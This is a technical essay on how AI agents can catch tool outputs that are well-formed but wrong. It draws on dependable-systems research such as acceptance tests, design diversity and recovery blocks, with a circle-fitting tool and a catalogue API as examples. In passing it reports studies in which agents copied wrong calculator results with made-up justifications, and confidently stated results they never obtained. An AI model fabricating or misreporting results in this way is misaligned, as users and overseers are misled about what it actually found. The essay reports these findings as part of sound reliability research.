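# Acceptance Tests, Design Diversity and Correlated Failures: Catching Tool Outputs That Are Valid but Wrong

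## Tool outputs that are valid but wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as search services, databases, calculators and other programs. The model writes a request, the tool returns a result, and the model uses the result in its next step or passes it on to the user. Some tool failures are easy to see, as when a server times out or rejects a request with an error message. A valid but wrong output has the right format and no error signal, but it is false or answers a different request from the one the agent sent. Engineers of aircraft and railway software faced this problem long before language models existed and developed two defences that can also be applied to an agent's tools. They tested each result against a criterion, or they compared it with the result of a separately built program.

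### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though everyday speech uses the words interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system delivers something other than correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault stays dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never reach the output. A program can also fail while doing exactly what its specification says, if the specification misdescribes what the system is for.

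The launch interceptor program, a small task used in several experiments on software faults, illustrates these terms. As part of an imaginary anti-missile system, the program receives a set of parameters and up to 100 points in a plane, representing radar echoes. It evaluates 15 conditions on the points, most of them geometric, combines the results by rules that come with the input, and decides whether to unlock the launch button. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 versions that students at two universities wrote from one specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports on versions that AI coding agents wrote from the same specification. The task suits such experiments because its inputs are plain numbers, so a generator can produce millions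 of random cases and a trusted reference program can determine which outputs are right. Each case yields 241 truth values to compare, so even a small error has a good chance of showing.

One of the 15 conditions holds when some three consecutive points "cannot all be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. The negative wording is awkward, so the example here is a tool that checks whether three points do fit in a circle of a given radius.

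Let the points be (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1). The smallest circle that contains them has its centre at (5,0) and a radius of 5. The first two points lie on it and the third lies well inside. A programmer who remembers that three points determine a circle may compute that circle instead. Its centre is (5,−12), the only point equally far from all three, and its radius is √(5² + 12²) = 13. Given a limit of 6, the tool compares 13 with 6 and returns "false", but the correct answer is "true" because the smallest circle's radius is only 5.

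The fault here is the code that computes the wrong circle, the error is the 13 stored instead of 5, and the failure is the "false" that reaches the caller. Whether the fault leads to a failure depends on the input. With a limit of 20 or 4, the stored radius is still wrong, but the tool returns the right answer ("true" for 20 and "false" for 4). Only limits from 5 up to 13 cause a failure for these points. No limit causes one for (0,0), (6,0) and (3,9), because every angle of that triangle is under 90 degrees and the circle through its corners is therefore also the smallest one that contains them. The fault stays dormant for such triangles, and a tester who tried only these would find nothing wrong.

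The fault causes an error in many programming languages if the three points lie exactly on a line, because no circle passes through all of them and the formula divides by zero. If the middle point is a tenth of a unit off the line, the same code returns a radius of about 125 without an error.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) describe a more everyday case in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. An agent asks a catalogue's API (the interface through which programs query it) how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation gives the name of one filter slightly wrong. The API ignores the unknown name, counts the samples that meet the other condition alone, and returns the total with a success status code. Of the 15 public research APIs they probed, 11 answered at least one request containing a plausible mistake without reporting an error.

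The errors in the two examples have different sources. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, trace a bad tool output to the input, the context available to the tool, or the tool itself. The circle tool fails on a good request, while the catalogue receives a flawed request and handles it as if it were sound. The difference hardly matters to the agent at first, because in both cases it gets a well-formed value and no sign of an error. The remedies differ, however, since correcting the filter name fixes the catalogue's output but no rewording of the request fixes the circle tool's.

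### Why the usual safeguards miss it

Software that runs tool calls commonly validates each response against a schema, a description of the fields a response must have and the type of each. The circle tool's schema is a single true-or-false value, so both the right answer and the wrong one satisfy it. A tighter schema can exclude a negative count or a date in the wrong format, but it still accepts a wrong count that is a non-negative integer.

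Status codes don't catch these errors either. The HTTP code 200 means that the server handled the request without detecting an error. The catalogue server detected none when it ignored a parameter it didn't use and completed its count.

Retrying a tool call does not correct a design fault, although it is the standard fix for temporary problems such as an overloaded server or a lost connection. The circle tool computes 13 for the same three points every time the agent calls it, so repeating the call adds no evidence that the answer is right. Dip and colleagues measured the effect of retrying with seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on a benchmark in which local services answer counting questions and the injected fault repeats on every call. In runs with a fault, the agents reported a wrong count 74.0% of the time without any safeguard and 74.4% of the time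 when the software sent every call twice and kept the second response.

On another benchmark, where faults occurred only once, the same double call achieved 60.4% task success, compared with 47.6% for Dip and colleagues' own consistency checks. Retrying is therefore useful for temporary faults, but it is risky when a call changes something in the world. In these experiments, it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

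A schema for the request helps more than one for the response. If the software lists the parameters a tool accepts and rejects any other, the agent can't send a request with a misnamed filter. Dip and colleagues tested this on nine real APIs, using documentation in which they had changed one filter name. Strictly typed calls of this kind cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 28.6%. With a similar check against the published parameters, most of the remaining errors came from APIs that take their filters inside a free-text query string, where the parameter list doesn't cover filter names. Such a list also doesn't catch a correct name with a value in the wrong format, and it doesn't help with the circle tool, whose request was correct.

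### How often agents notice

A language model may detect a wrong value that the surrounding software lets through, but an early study by Sun and colleagues showed that this check was unreliable. They had five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, solve 300 short equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), with a broken calculator. It returned the right answer with a digit changed, with digits added or removed, or with the sign flipped. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. In the worst case, accuracy fell 47% below what the model achieved without a calculator.

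A short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89% when the models reasoned step by step. Sun and colleagues then asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was right half the time. With no warning and no step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 judged 92% of the results correctly and Command-R, a smaller model, 62%. The larger models rejected most of the wrong results even for equations they had failed to solve, which suggests that recognising a wrong answer can be easier than producing the right one. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results too. In a harder setting, two vision-language models judged the outputs of a household robot's object detector and action planner. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, were about 60 to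 70 out of 100.

All these models are long out of date, and unlike a model taking a test, an agent at work meets the wrong value in the middle of a plan, without being asked to judge it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested that situation on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools run as small programs that keep their own state, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel booking service. He injected either no fault or one fault into each run, usually early. A tool timed out, disappeared from the list of tools, or rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, and each of these faults produced an error message. The remaining fault was silent, because the call succeeded but the agent received a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, a list with an item missing or a record with a field replaced.

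The study tested six models, one reasoning model and one ordinary model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. The analysis covered 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, because in the rest the agent never called the tool that carried the fault. Another language model read the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

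| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Was missing | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Rejected a renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Returned a wrong value in the right format | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| Worked correctly | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Across all faults with an error message, agents reacted in 91.3% of trials. They reacted to the silent fault in 58.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.7% to 71.2%, which is wide because the trials share only 24 tasks. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong (bottom row), so in some of the silent-fault trials they would have reacted anyway. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when the value is wrong, they noticed only (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the wrong values.

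In this experiment, reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points over 450 matched pairs of trials, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Neither difference measurably changed recovery. The effect was clearest in the Qwen pair, at 16.6 points on detection, while the DeepSeek pair showed no reliable difference. Three pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result does count against choosing the reasoning version of a model as a safeguard.

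Telling the agent to check tool results did not help either. Kraishan ran a second set of trials on the Claude pair with an added instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. Detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A similar warning had worked for Sun and colleagues. Kraishan suggests this was because their models had a single output to judge, while his had to spot an anomaly in the middle of a longer task. In the calculator problems, unlike in most tool calls, the model could also often work out the answer itself and compare it with the output.

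In the last column of the table, Kraishan counted a run as recovered if every field of the environment ended with the same value as in the same model's run of the task without a fault. This avoids blaming the fault when a model could not do the task anyway. But the models' output varies from run to run, and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The silent fault's 60.4% makes it look harmless, which is misleading because the measure covers only the state of the environment and not what the agent told the user. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user still leaves every field correct.

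The detection figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a model judged detection from what the agents wrote. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. Kraishan also coded 92 trials by hand and agreed with the judge on 85.9% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.69 after correcting for chance agreement. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two model judges reached a kappa of only 0.58 when they sorted agents' behaviour into categories, but 0.91 when they compared the final answer with the known truth. By the second, more reliable measure, agents confidently stated a result they had never obtained in 6% to 26% of that paper's runs with a fault.

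The highest failure rates also come from grading the final answer, and they are for newer models. In Dip and colleagues' counting benchmark, three versions of GPT-5.6 with no safeguard reported a wrong count in 59.0%, 62.3% and 89.4% of runs with a fault. The version with the highest rate, Sol, answered 98.6% of the tasks correctly when there was no fault, so lack of skill does not explain its wrong counts. The catalogue in that benchmark returns only a number, so the agent cannot see that an item is missing or that a fuel level exceeds the size of the tank, as it sometimes could in Kraishan's tasks. The circle tool's output of "false" contains even less that a reader could check.

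### Testing the result or comparing it

A designer who cannot rely on the format, the status code or the agent's attention to catch a wrong output has to add an external check. An acceptance test checks the output against a criterion to determine whether it should be used, and doesn't require the right answer in advance. For the circle tool, a few lines of code can draw a circle of the permitted radius around the midpoint of the two points farthest apart. With a limit of 6 and a centre at (5,0), the three points lie 5, 5 and 1 from the centre, so they all fit and the tool's "false" is wrong.

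A cross-check runs a second tool on the same points and treats disagreement as a warning. If the second tool computes the smallest circle, it returns "true" and the disagreement exposes the fault. If, like the first, it computes the circle through all three points, both tools return "false" and the comparison passes. This can easily happen with separately written programs. Ron and colleagues found that many coding agents had made this mistake.

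For either kind of check, the designer has to ask what information it uses that the tool's answer did not. The midpoint test uses what it means for points to fit in a circle, which the faulty formula does not express. A second program adds information only where its writer, human or model, understood the geometry differently from the first program's writer. Another query through the same channel may add none. The benchmark in *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) makes this an experimental condition. A proxy alters the results of successful tool calls but leaves the source data intact, so an agent can still find the truth by checking. In some trials, the proxy can corrupt the agent's checks as well.

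## Writing an acceptance test

To reject a wrong count of catalogue samples, a program needs information about the count beyond the answer it is checking. This could be the size of the whole collection, or the count the same API returned for a broader request a minute earlier. An acceptance test is code that uses such information to check the output. The information is usually incomplete, so the test rejects some wrong outputs and accepts others, and how useful it is depends on which mistakes the tool makes.

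### Seven kinds of check

*The use of self checks and voting in software error detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990) studies checks that programmers add to existing software and lists seven kinds. The table applies each kind to an agent's tool.

| Kind of check | Example | A wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Replication: do the job again by other means and compare | The agent's software adds up the invoice lines and compares the sum with the accounting tool's total | An invoice is missing from the lines and therefore from both sums |
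| Timing: check how long the call took | A test suite that normally runs for four minutes reports "all passed" after one second | The suite runs for four minutes with the decisive test switched off |
| Reversal: work back from the output to the input | A currency tool converts 200 euros to dollars, and the software converts the dollars back and expects 200 euros | The tool uses last week's exchange rate in both directions |
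| Coding: use redundancy built into the data | The software recomputes the check digit of the ISBN (book number) that a library search returned | The search returns the valid ISBN of a different book |
| Reasonableness: compare the value with known limits | The software rejects a fuel level above the tank's capacity | The tool reports the level of another vehicle with the same tank |
| Structural: check that the parts of the answer fit together | A list of orders must have as many entries as its "total" field states, and no order number may occur twice | The database left an order out before it counted the total |
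| Diagnostic: give the tool a problem with a known answer | Before a real request, the software asks the circle tool whether (0,0), (6,0) and (3,9) fit in a circle of radius 6 | The tool computes the wrong circle for triangles with an angle over 90 degrees, which this one does not have |

A replication check on an agent's tool has to produce the result by a different method, because repeating the same call repeats any design fault. In the invoice example, the check does the addition differently, but both sums take the list of lines from the same place, so the check would miss an error in that list.

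Coding checks are precise and take little computation, but they test only a narrow property. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN is chosen to make a weighted sum of all the digits divisible by ten, so changing any single digit makes the check fail. This catches an ISBN that a language model has copied with one digit wrong, but one the model has made up still passes about one time in ten.

The main work in writing a reasonableness check is choosing the limits. A check that a bank balance is between zero and a million would accept most customers' correct balances, but also most wrong ones. Narrowing the range catches more errors but also rejects more correct balances. Comparing the balance with other data usually gives a tighter limit than a fixed range. If the software has yesterday's balance and today's transactions, it can require the new balance to equal their sum, which catches an error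 of even one cent. But the test then depends on the transaction data being complete, so a missing transaction can make it reject a correct balance.

A diagnostic check tests the tool on a problem with a known answer instead of examining the tool's answer to the current request. It works well for detecting changes that affect many requests at once, such as a provider renaming a filter, and the software can run it once an hour instead of at every call. The check is informative only if the test problem resembles the agent's real requests.

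### Relations between runs

Often nobody knows the right answer or even its rough size, but it is clear how the answers to two requests must be related. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. For example, shuffling a list must not change its average, and a narrower filter cannot return more rows than a broader one.

Suppose the catalogue holds 1,200 soil samples, 300 of them collected after 2020. The agent requests the number collected after 2020 but misnames the date filter, so the API ignores it and returns 1,200. The software then requests the total number of soil samples, which is also 1,200. The test only requires that the narrower count not exceed the broader one, so the wrong count passes. Requiring the narrower count to be strictly smaller would catch this error, but would also reject a correct count if every soil sample had been collected after 2020.

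A better relation is that the number of samples collected after 2020 plus the number collected up to the end of 2020 cannot exceed the total. If the tool ignores the date filter, both counts are 1,200, and their sum of 2,400 exceeds the total of 1,200. The test should not require the sum to equal the total, because samples without a recorded date are in neither group. A simpler variant needs only one extra call, for samples collected after the year 3000. Any count above zero shows that the filter had no effect.

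Whether a test catches the circle tool's fault depends on the relation it checks. The answer must not change when the three points are listed in a different order, rotated or shifted together. The faulty formula satisfies all these relations, because the circle through three points moves and turns with them. A more useful relation is that if three points fit in a circle of a given size, they must still fit after one of them moves to a place inside the triangle they form. For (0,0), (10,0) and (5,4) with a radius limit of 6, the faulty tool computes a radius of about 5.1 and returns "true". When (5,4) is replaced by (5,1), which lies inside that triangle, the tool computes a radius of 13 and returns "false". The two answers contradict each other, and the software can detect this without knowing either correct radius.

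A contradiction doesn't show which of the two runs went wrong. If the tool answers the agent's request correctly but fails on the extra one, the test rejects a correct answer. Checking a relation also takes at least one more call, so the method suits tools that only read data. With a booking tool, the extra call would book a second, slightly different trip.

### Where checking is easier than computing

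For some tasks, testing whether an answer is right takes far less computation than finding it. Factoring the product of two large primes can be infeasible, but a computer can quickly check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors. A sorted list is correct if each item is at least as large as the one before it and the items are the same as in the original list.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined this idea precisely in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1995). Their result checker receives a program and one input, and may call the program on other inputs as well. With high probability, the checker must accept if the program is right on all inputs, and reject if the program's answer to the given input is wrong. It may do either if the program answers this input correctly but fails on others. Not counting its calls to the program, the checker must also take much less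 time than computing the answer would. This rules out a checker that simply solves the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake.

Matrix multiplication is the standard example. A tool returns C as the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes 1,000³, or a billion, multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about three million steps. If C is right, the two results always agree, though in practice the comparison has to allow for rounding. If C is wrong anywhere, they differ with a probability of at least one half. After 20 random vectors, or about 60 million steps, a wrong C has less than a one in a million chance of having passed every time. This guarantee holds for any kind of fault in the tool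 because the randomness comes from the checker.

Few of an agent's tools do work of this kind, but many have outputs that are easy to check in part. If a calendar tool proposes a time for a meeting of five people, the software can look up whether all five are free. If the tool reports that no common time exists, the software has to repeat the search to confirm it. Similarly, the software can confirm that a proposed flight exists and what it costs, but not that it is the cheapest.

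The midpoint test for the circle tool is one-sided too. If all three points lie inside the circle it draws, an answer of "false" must be wrong; otherwise the test is inconclusive. For example, the points (0,0), (6,0) and (3,9) fit in a circle of radius 5, but with a radius limit of 5.5 the test misses it, because (6,0) is about 6.4 away from the midpoint it uses. A designer who controls the tool can close part of this gap by making it return the centre of a suitable circle with every "true", so that the caller only needs to measure three distances to check the answer.

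van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, discuss inverse functions as a route to a complete check. When a program computes y from x and the reverse calculation is simple, the check is unlikely to be faulty itself, and even less likely to fail on the same input in a matching way. They add that for many problems, perhaps most, no such perfect check exists. A later experiment in van der Meulen (2008), *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, confirmed how restrictive this is. Looking for a suitable task in a collection of programming problems, he found that only a small subset allowed any meaningful check, because the output was often just a number or a few numbers that could not be related back to the input.

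### What 24 programmers' checks caught

Leveson and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how well programmers write partial checks. They took eight of the launch interceptor programs that students had written for the 1986 study and gave each to three programmers, 24 in all. Working independently, the programmers first wrote a total of 477 checks from the specification alone. They then received the code, built their checks into it and added more.

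Only 34 of all the checks detected a fault, partly because there were few faults to find. Of those 34, only four were written from the specification alone. The rest were written once the programmers had the code, when they could see which calculations looked fragile and test the intermediate results. Together, the checks found 12 of the 20 faults known from earlier testing. Some programmers were much better at finding faults than others.

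The checks missed faults for several reasons. Some tested a property that the faulty result also had. Others would have worked but were in the wrong place, for instance on a branch that the program did not take when it went wrong. Some called the program's own faulty code to compute the value they compared against. The checks also raised many false alarms, and some of the added code introduced new faults into the programs. Checks need testing like any other code, because they are written by the same sort of people under the same sort of pressure.

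One programmer rewrote the entire program as his check, which is the most extreme form of replication. His version caught 13 of the original's 80 failures (16%). In the other 67 cases, both programs produced the same wrong result, so the check passed. Rewriting the program took far more effort than writing a range check. Blum and Kannan's condition on running time excludes this design on principle, and the 67 identical failures are a practical reason to exclude it too.

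In the experiment, the checks also exposed six previously unknown faults, although earlier tests had compared the outputs of 28 versions (the 27 students' programs and the reference program) on a million random inputs. Leveson and colleagues think this happened because the checks could access the program's internal state while it ran, whereas voting compares only final results. A check inside the circle tool could detect the stored radius of 13 even when the final answer happens to be correct. Comparing intermediate values across versions would not achieve the same, because versions that had to produce the same intermediate values would hardly be different programs.

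In a further run on 100,000 new inputs, voting found eight faults that the checks missed, the checks found eight that voting missed, and both methods found another ten. Each method alone found 18 of the 26 faults, or 69%. These figures count faults, not wrong outputs, so they do not show what share of wrong outputs each method would have caught. They do suggest that neither method is a substitute for the other.

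An agent usually has even less information about how its tools work than voting does, because a hosted API returns only a final value. If the designer can influence the tool, it is worth having it also return some details of how it got the result, such as the filters it applied, the number of records it searched, or the exchange rate and its date. The catalogue's wrong count would be easy to catch if the response listed the filters the server applied, because the date filter would be missing.

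### Checks on thousands of programs

Eight programs are too few to show how a check performs on programs in general. Van der Meulen and colleagues got many more from the Online Judge, a website where people submit solutions to programming problems. They wrote checks for three of the problems and ran them on every author's first submission, right or wrong. One problem had 13,575 such submissions.

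That problem concerns a number sequence. Starting from a whole number, one halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until reaching 1. Given two numbers, the program has to find the length of the longest sequence that starts anywhere between them. The answer takes some work to compute, but a lower bound is simple. Because no step can do more than halve a number, a sequence must contain more numbers than the base-2 logarithm of its start, so one that starts at 32 must contain more than five. One test checked each output against this bound for the larger of the two inputs. Other tests compared the outputs of different runs. Swapping the two inputs must not change the answer, and if the range is split in two, the larger of the two answers must equal the answer for the whole range.

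To measure a check's effect, they compared the probability of an undetected failure with and without it, averaged over a pool of programs. They then removed the worst programs one at a time to see whether the check still helped as the pool became more reliable. Most of the time, a check on the sequence problem reduced undetected failures by a factor of only about 1.2. The logarithm bound reached a factor of 3.2 in one narrow range, where the pool contained many programs that failed when both inputs were the same number. Swapping the inputs cannot expose this fault, because the swapped request is identical to the original. The swap did catch another common mistake, in which a loop never ran when the first input was larger, so the program returned 0 or −1.

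The other two problems gave similar results. One is to compute the percentage of a formula's values that are primes. Rejecting negative percentages had virtually no effect, because programmers' mistakes did not produce them, and rejecting values above 100 had little. Splitting the range in two and combining the percentages worked much better. In the third problem, on divisibility, checking a relation between runs caught hardly anything, while a one-line rule for the cases where the answer must be "yes" reduced undetected failures by a factor of up to 1.6. For pools that failed on between one input in 10,000 and one in 100, the gains across all three problems ranged from 1 (no gain) to 4, and the average gain for each check was less than 2.

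Comparing two separately written programs for the sequence problem reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100. The gap is large, but a second full program also takes far more work to write than a line that computes a logarithm. All the programs were small, students probably wrote most of them, and the inputs were pairs of small numbers. The authors saw no way to predict which of their checks would be useful. However, checks on a single output and relations between runs tended to catch different faults, so using both helped.

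The checks in that experiment were correct. For a later experiment, van der Meulen published the checker as a separate problem on the Online Judge and had strangers write it. The programs under test had to turn a string of letters into a palindrome by inserting as few letters as possible. The checker had to confirm, among other things, that the result reads the same in both directions, that it contains the original letters in order, and that the stated number of insertions matches the result's length. He combined 196 programs with 118 checkers. None of the checkers fully met the specification, partly because it was ambiguous about empty strings, and 54 of them misread one requirement in the same harmless way.

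On average, these imperfect checkers did almost as well as a correct one, except with highly reliable programs. Van der Meulen had first removed checkers that rejected many correct outputs, assuming a developer would soon notice them. Even a correct checker reduced undetected failures by a factor of only about three at best, partly because it missed the most common mistake among the faulty programs. Five programs inserted more letters than necessary and were wrong on 54% of inputs. The checker caught none of these failures because it had no rule for the smallest possible number of letters. Finding that number is the hard part of the task, so a test for it would have to solve the problem again.

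Several checkers broke down when the string contained control characters, which are codes that do not stand for a printable letter. Faulty palindrome programs sometimes read past the end of their memory and printed these characters, so the checkers tended to fail when they were most needed. The experiment counted an output as accepted if the checker crashed or returned nothing. An agent's designer also has to decide how to treat such cases, and the software may already have a default setting for them. If the agent uses the output whenever the test code raises an exception, a badly mangled result can be accepted because it crashes the test.

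The two works differ on whether checks are worth keeping once a program has become reliable. In the 2005 paper, checks were most effective on unreliable programs. By 2008 van der Meulen had concluded that their benefit did not depend on reliability and that programmers should not remove them at the end of development. Some checks in his palindrome results did well on the best programs, which supports his view, but the pattern was erratic and comes from one problem. He also warns that a correction can make a program's failures harder to detect. If a program should return 21 but returns 27, a check that the result is at most 25 rejects it. If a partial repair changes the result to 23, it is still wrong but passes the check.

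### Coverage, false alarms and what gets through

Three numbers determine what a test achieves: the share of outputs that are wrong, the coverage (the share of wrong outputs the test catches) and the false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs it rejects). If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a test with 60% coverage and a 3% false alarm rate would, over 1,000 calls, catch about 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and reject about 29 of the 950 correct ones.

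| | Test rejects | Test accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 28.5 | 921.5 | 950 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Of the 58.5 alarms, 30 are real. That is only about half, because the 3% false alarm rate applies to 950 correct outputs, while the coverage applies to only 50 wrong ones. Of the 941.5 outputs the agent goes on to use, 20 are wrong, so the test has cut the error rate from 5% to 2.1%.

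In general, with w for the share of wrong outputs, c for the coverage and f for the false alarm rate, the share of wrong outputs among those accepted is

w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

and the share of alarms that are real is

wc / [wc + (1 − w)f].

Raising coverage reduces the error rate among accepted outputs far more than reducing false alarms does. At 90% coverage, 5 of the 926.5 outputs that pass are wrong, or 0.5%. Removing every false alarm instead leaves the error rate at 2.1%, though it spares the agent 28.5 needless interruptions. If the tool improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, the same test raises 35.7 alarms per 1,000 calls, of which 6 are real. Five out of six alarms are then false, and whoever handles them may start to ignore them, even though the test works as well as before.

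The formulas also help decide whether a test is worth having. Let L be the cost of using a wrong output, a the cost of dealing with an alarm, and r the cost of running the test once, and assume that dealing with an alarm always leads to a correct answer. In the example, the test is worth having if 30L is greater than 58.5a + 1,000r. If running the test costs almost nothing, a wrong output has to cost about twice as much as an alarm. If each run costs a twentieth as much as an alarm, as it might when the test makes extra calls, a wrong output has to cost about 3.6 times as much.

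A test that catches a share c of failures reduces the undetected ones by a factor of 1/(1 − c), so each of Van der Meulen's gains corresponds to a level of coverage. The average gain of less than 2 means coverage under 50%, and the frequent gain of 1.2 means about 17%. The 60% in the example corresponds to a gain of 2.5, which is somewhat generous for a simple check on a program that is already fairly reliable.

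A test's coverage also depends on the faults in the programs it checks, as van der Meulen and colleagues stress. If a developer randomly changes numbers in correct outputs and the test rejects 60% of the altered outputs, the developer has measured its coverage of random changes, but its coverage of misnamed filters may be zero.

### When the agent's own model writes the test

A designer can write tests by hand for the ten tools an agent uses most, but it would be impractical to write one for every request the agent will send. The agent's own model could write a test for each call. Unlike a fixed test, this test could include conditions from the user's request, such as "the hotel must be within two kilometres of the station". However, the model would base the test on the same interpretation of the task that produced the request. If it misinterpreted the documentation and sent the wrong filter,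 a test based on that interpretation would accept the result.

The risk is greatest when a model wrote the tool itself. A model that makes the circle tool's mistake, as many of Ron and colleagues' coding agents did, is likely to repeat it in the test, like the programmer who rewrote the program as his check. His coverage was 13 out of 80, or about 16%. With that coverage and everything else in the calculation above unchanged, the test catches 8 of the 50 wrong outputs and misses 42. Of the outputs the agent then uses, 4.3% are wrong, compared with 5% without any test, and only about one alarm in five is real. The 16% figure comes from one person and one program, and a model may do better or worse, but it shows how little a test can achieve when its author shares the tool's mistake.

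The software can avoid some of this by asking the model for properties that a right answer must have and forbidding it to recompute the answer. This steers the model away from replication and towards the midpoint test and the relations between runs. The software should also have the model write the test before the call, since a model that has already seen a count of 1,200 may choose limits that 1,200 satisfies. If the 1990 results carry over to models, the software should not withhold the tool's code, because 30 of the 34 effective checks came from programmers who could see the code. Those programmers' failures suggest a narrower rule, that the model may read the code but the test must not call it to get the value for comparison.

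A generated test needs to be tested itself before the software relies on it. Three of the 118 palindrome checkers accepted every input, a fault that running them only on correct outputs would not have revealed. The software can take a few answers known to be correct and introduce errors the tool is likely to make, such as dropping an item, ignoring a filter or substituting another customer's record. A test that accepts all the altered answers is worthless. The unaltered answers can be used to measure the false alarm rate, but a few are not enough. If a test accepts 100 correct outputs in a row, its false alarm rate may still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Nobody will have 100 correct outputs for a test that the model writes for a single call and then discards, which is a reason to keep and reuse tests that have worked well.

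## Falling back when a check fails

When an acceptance test rejects the catalogue's count of soil samples, the agent still needs a count. The software that runs its tool calls can send the request again, get the count another way, report that no count is available, or ask a person. It can also pass on the rejected count with a warning. A warning is the easiest response to build, but it hardly reduced the number of wrong answers when Dip and colleagues tried it.

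### The recovery block

*A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery* (Horning, Lauer and colleagues, 1974) describes a way to structure programs so that they detect errors and restart from automatically saved information. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978, first published in 1975), Randell wanted such recovery to cope with design faults left in the software as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. The resulting structure, the recovery block, consists of a primary program, one or more alternates that do the same job, and an acceptance test. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Simcox, 1988), a study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, sets out six steps, which the table applies to the catalogue.

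| Step | In a program | For a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the state | Record the data that the block may change | Mark the current end of the agent's context and copy any files the call may change |
| 2. Run the primary | Execute the preferred program | Request the number of samples collected after 2020 |
| 3. Test the result | Run the acceptance test | Check that the counts before and after the cut-off date do not add up to more than the total |
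| 4. If it passes | Discard the saved state and continue | Add the count to the agent's context |
| 5. If it fails | Restore the state, run the next alternate and test again | Delete the rejected count, download the sample records, count the dates in code and test that number |
| 6. If no alternate passes | Signal a failure to the caller | Tell the agent that the count is not available |

A timeout or an error message counts as a failed test and leads to step 5. The alternate in the table works because it reads the dates itself and doesn't need the misnamed filter.

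An alternate may be cruder than the primary. Simcox suggests tracking aircraft by radar with a full Kalman filter (a statistical estimate of position) as the primary, a simpler filter as the first alternate, and dead reckoning from the last known course as the last resort. A currency tool could fall back on yesterday's published exchange rate, as long as it tells the agent the rate's date.

Simcox also suggests keeping the previous release of a program as the alternate to a new one. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that this would be a mistake if the new release fixed a safety problem. They also describe a failure at NATS, the British air traffic control company, where a software fault shut down the main flight server. The standby server ran the same software and also shut down, which affected up to 1,900 flights. An agent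 that falls back from one data service to another would be in a similar position if both resold the same database.

### What the software cannot restore

Step 5 assumes that the software can undo what the primary did. If the call only read data, the software just has to delete the result from the agent's context. It can also undo changes to a file or a database if it made a copy first. But it cannot unsend an email, and a refund does not always make up for a wrong payment.

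Simcox discusses this problem at the boundary between the parts of a system that can return to an earlier state and the parts that cannot. Designers need forward recovery there, which means reaching an acceptable state without going back. For an agent, this could be a cancellation or a correcting email. Simcox warns that such mechanisms depend heavily on the application and can be difficult to design. It is usually easier to test before the irreversible step. For example, a booking tool can return a draft with the dates and price for the software to test before it confirms the booking.

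Timeouts need particular care with such tools. If a payment call times out, the payment may have gone through even though the reply was lost, so an alternate that pays by another route could pay the bill twice. The software should check the account for the payment before trying the alternate.

A wrong value that passed the test earlier is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent accepts the count of 1,200 in step 3, chooses a laboratory that can handle 1,200 samples in step 5, and finds a contradiction in step 9. Restoring the state from just before step 9 leaves the count in the context, along with everything the agent concluded from it. The software has to restore the state from before step 3 and discard all later work, including work that didn't depend on the count.

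Programs that exchange data while they run have a similar problem. If one goes back to an earlier state, others that used its data must go back too, and this can continue until every program is at its starting point. Randell and Xu (2025) trace the history of this "domino effect" and of the "conversations" their group at Newcastle devised to prevent it. In a conversation, several programs set up their restart points together, exchange data only with each other, and leave at the same time. Agents that share notes could follow the same rule and release nothing outside the group until a final check has passed.

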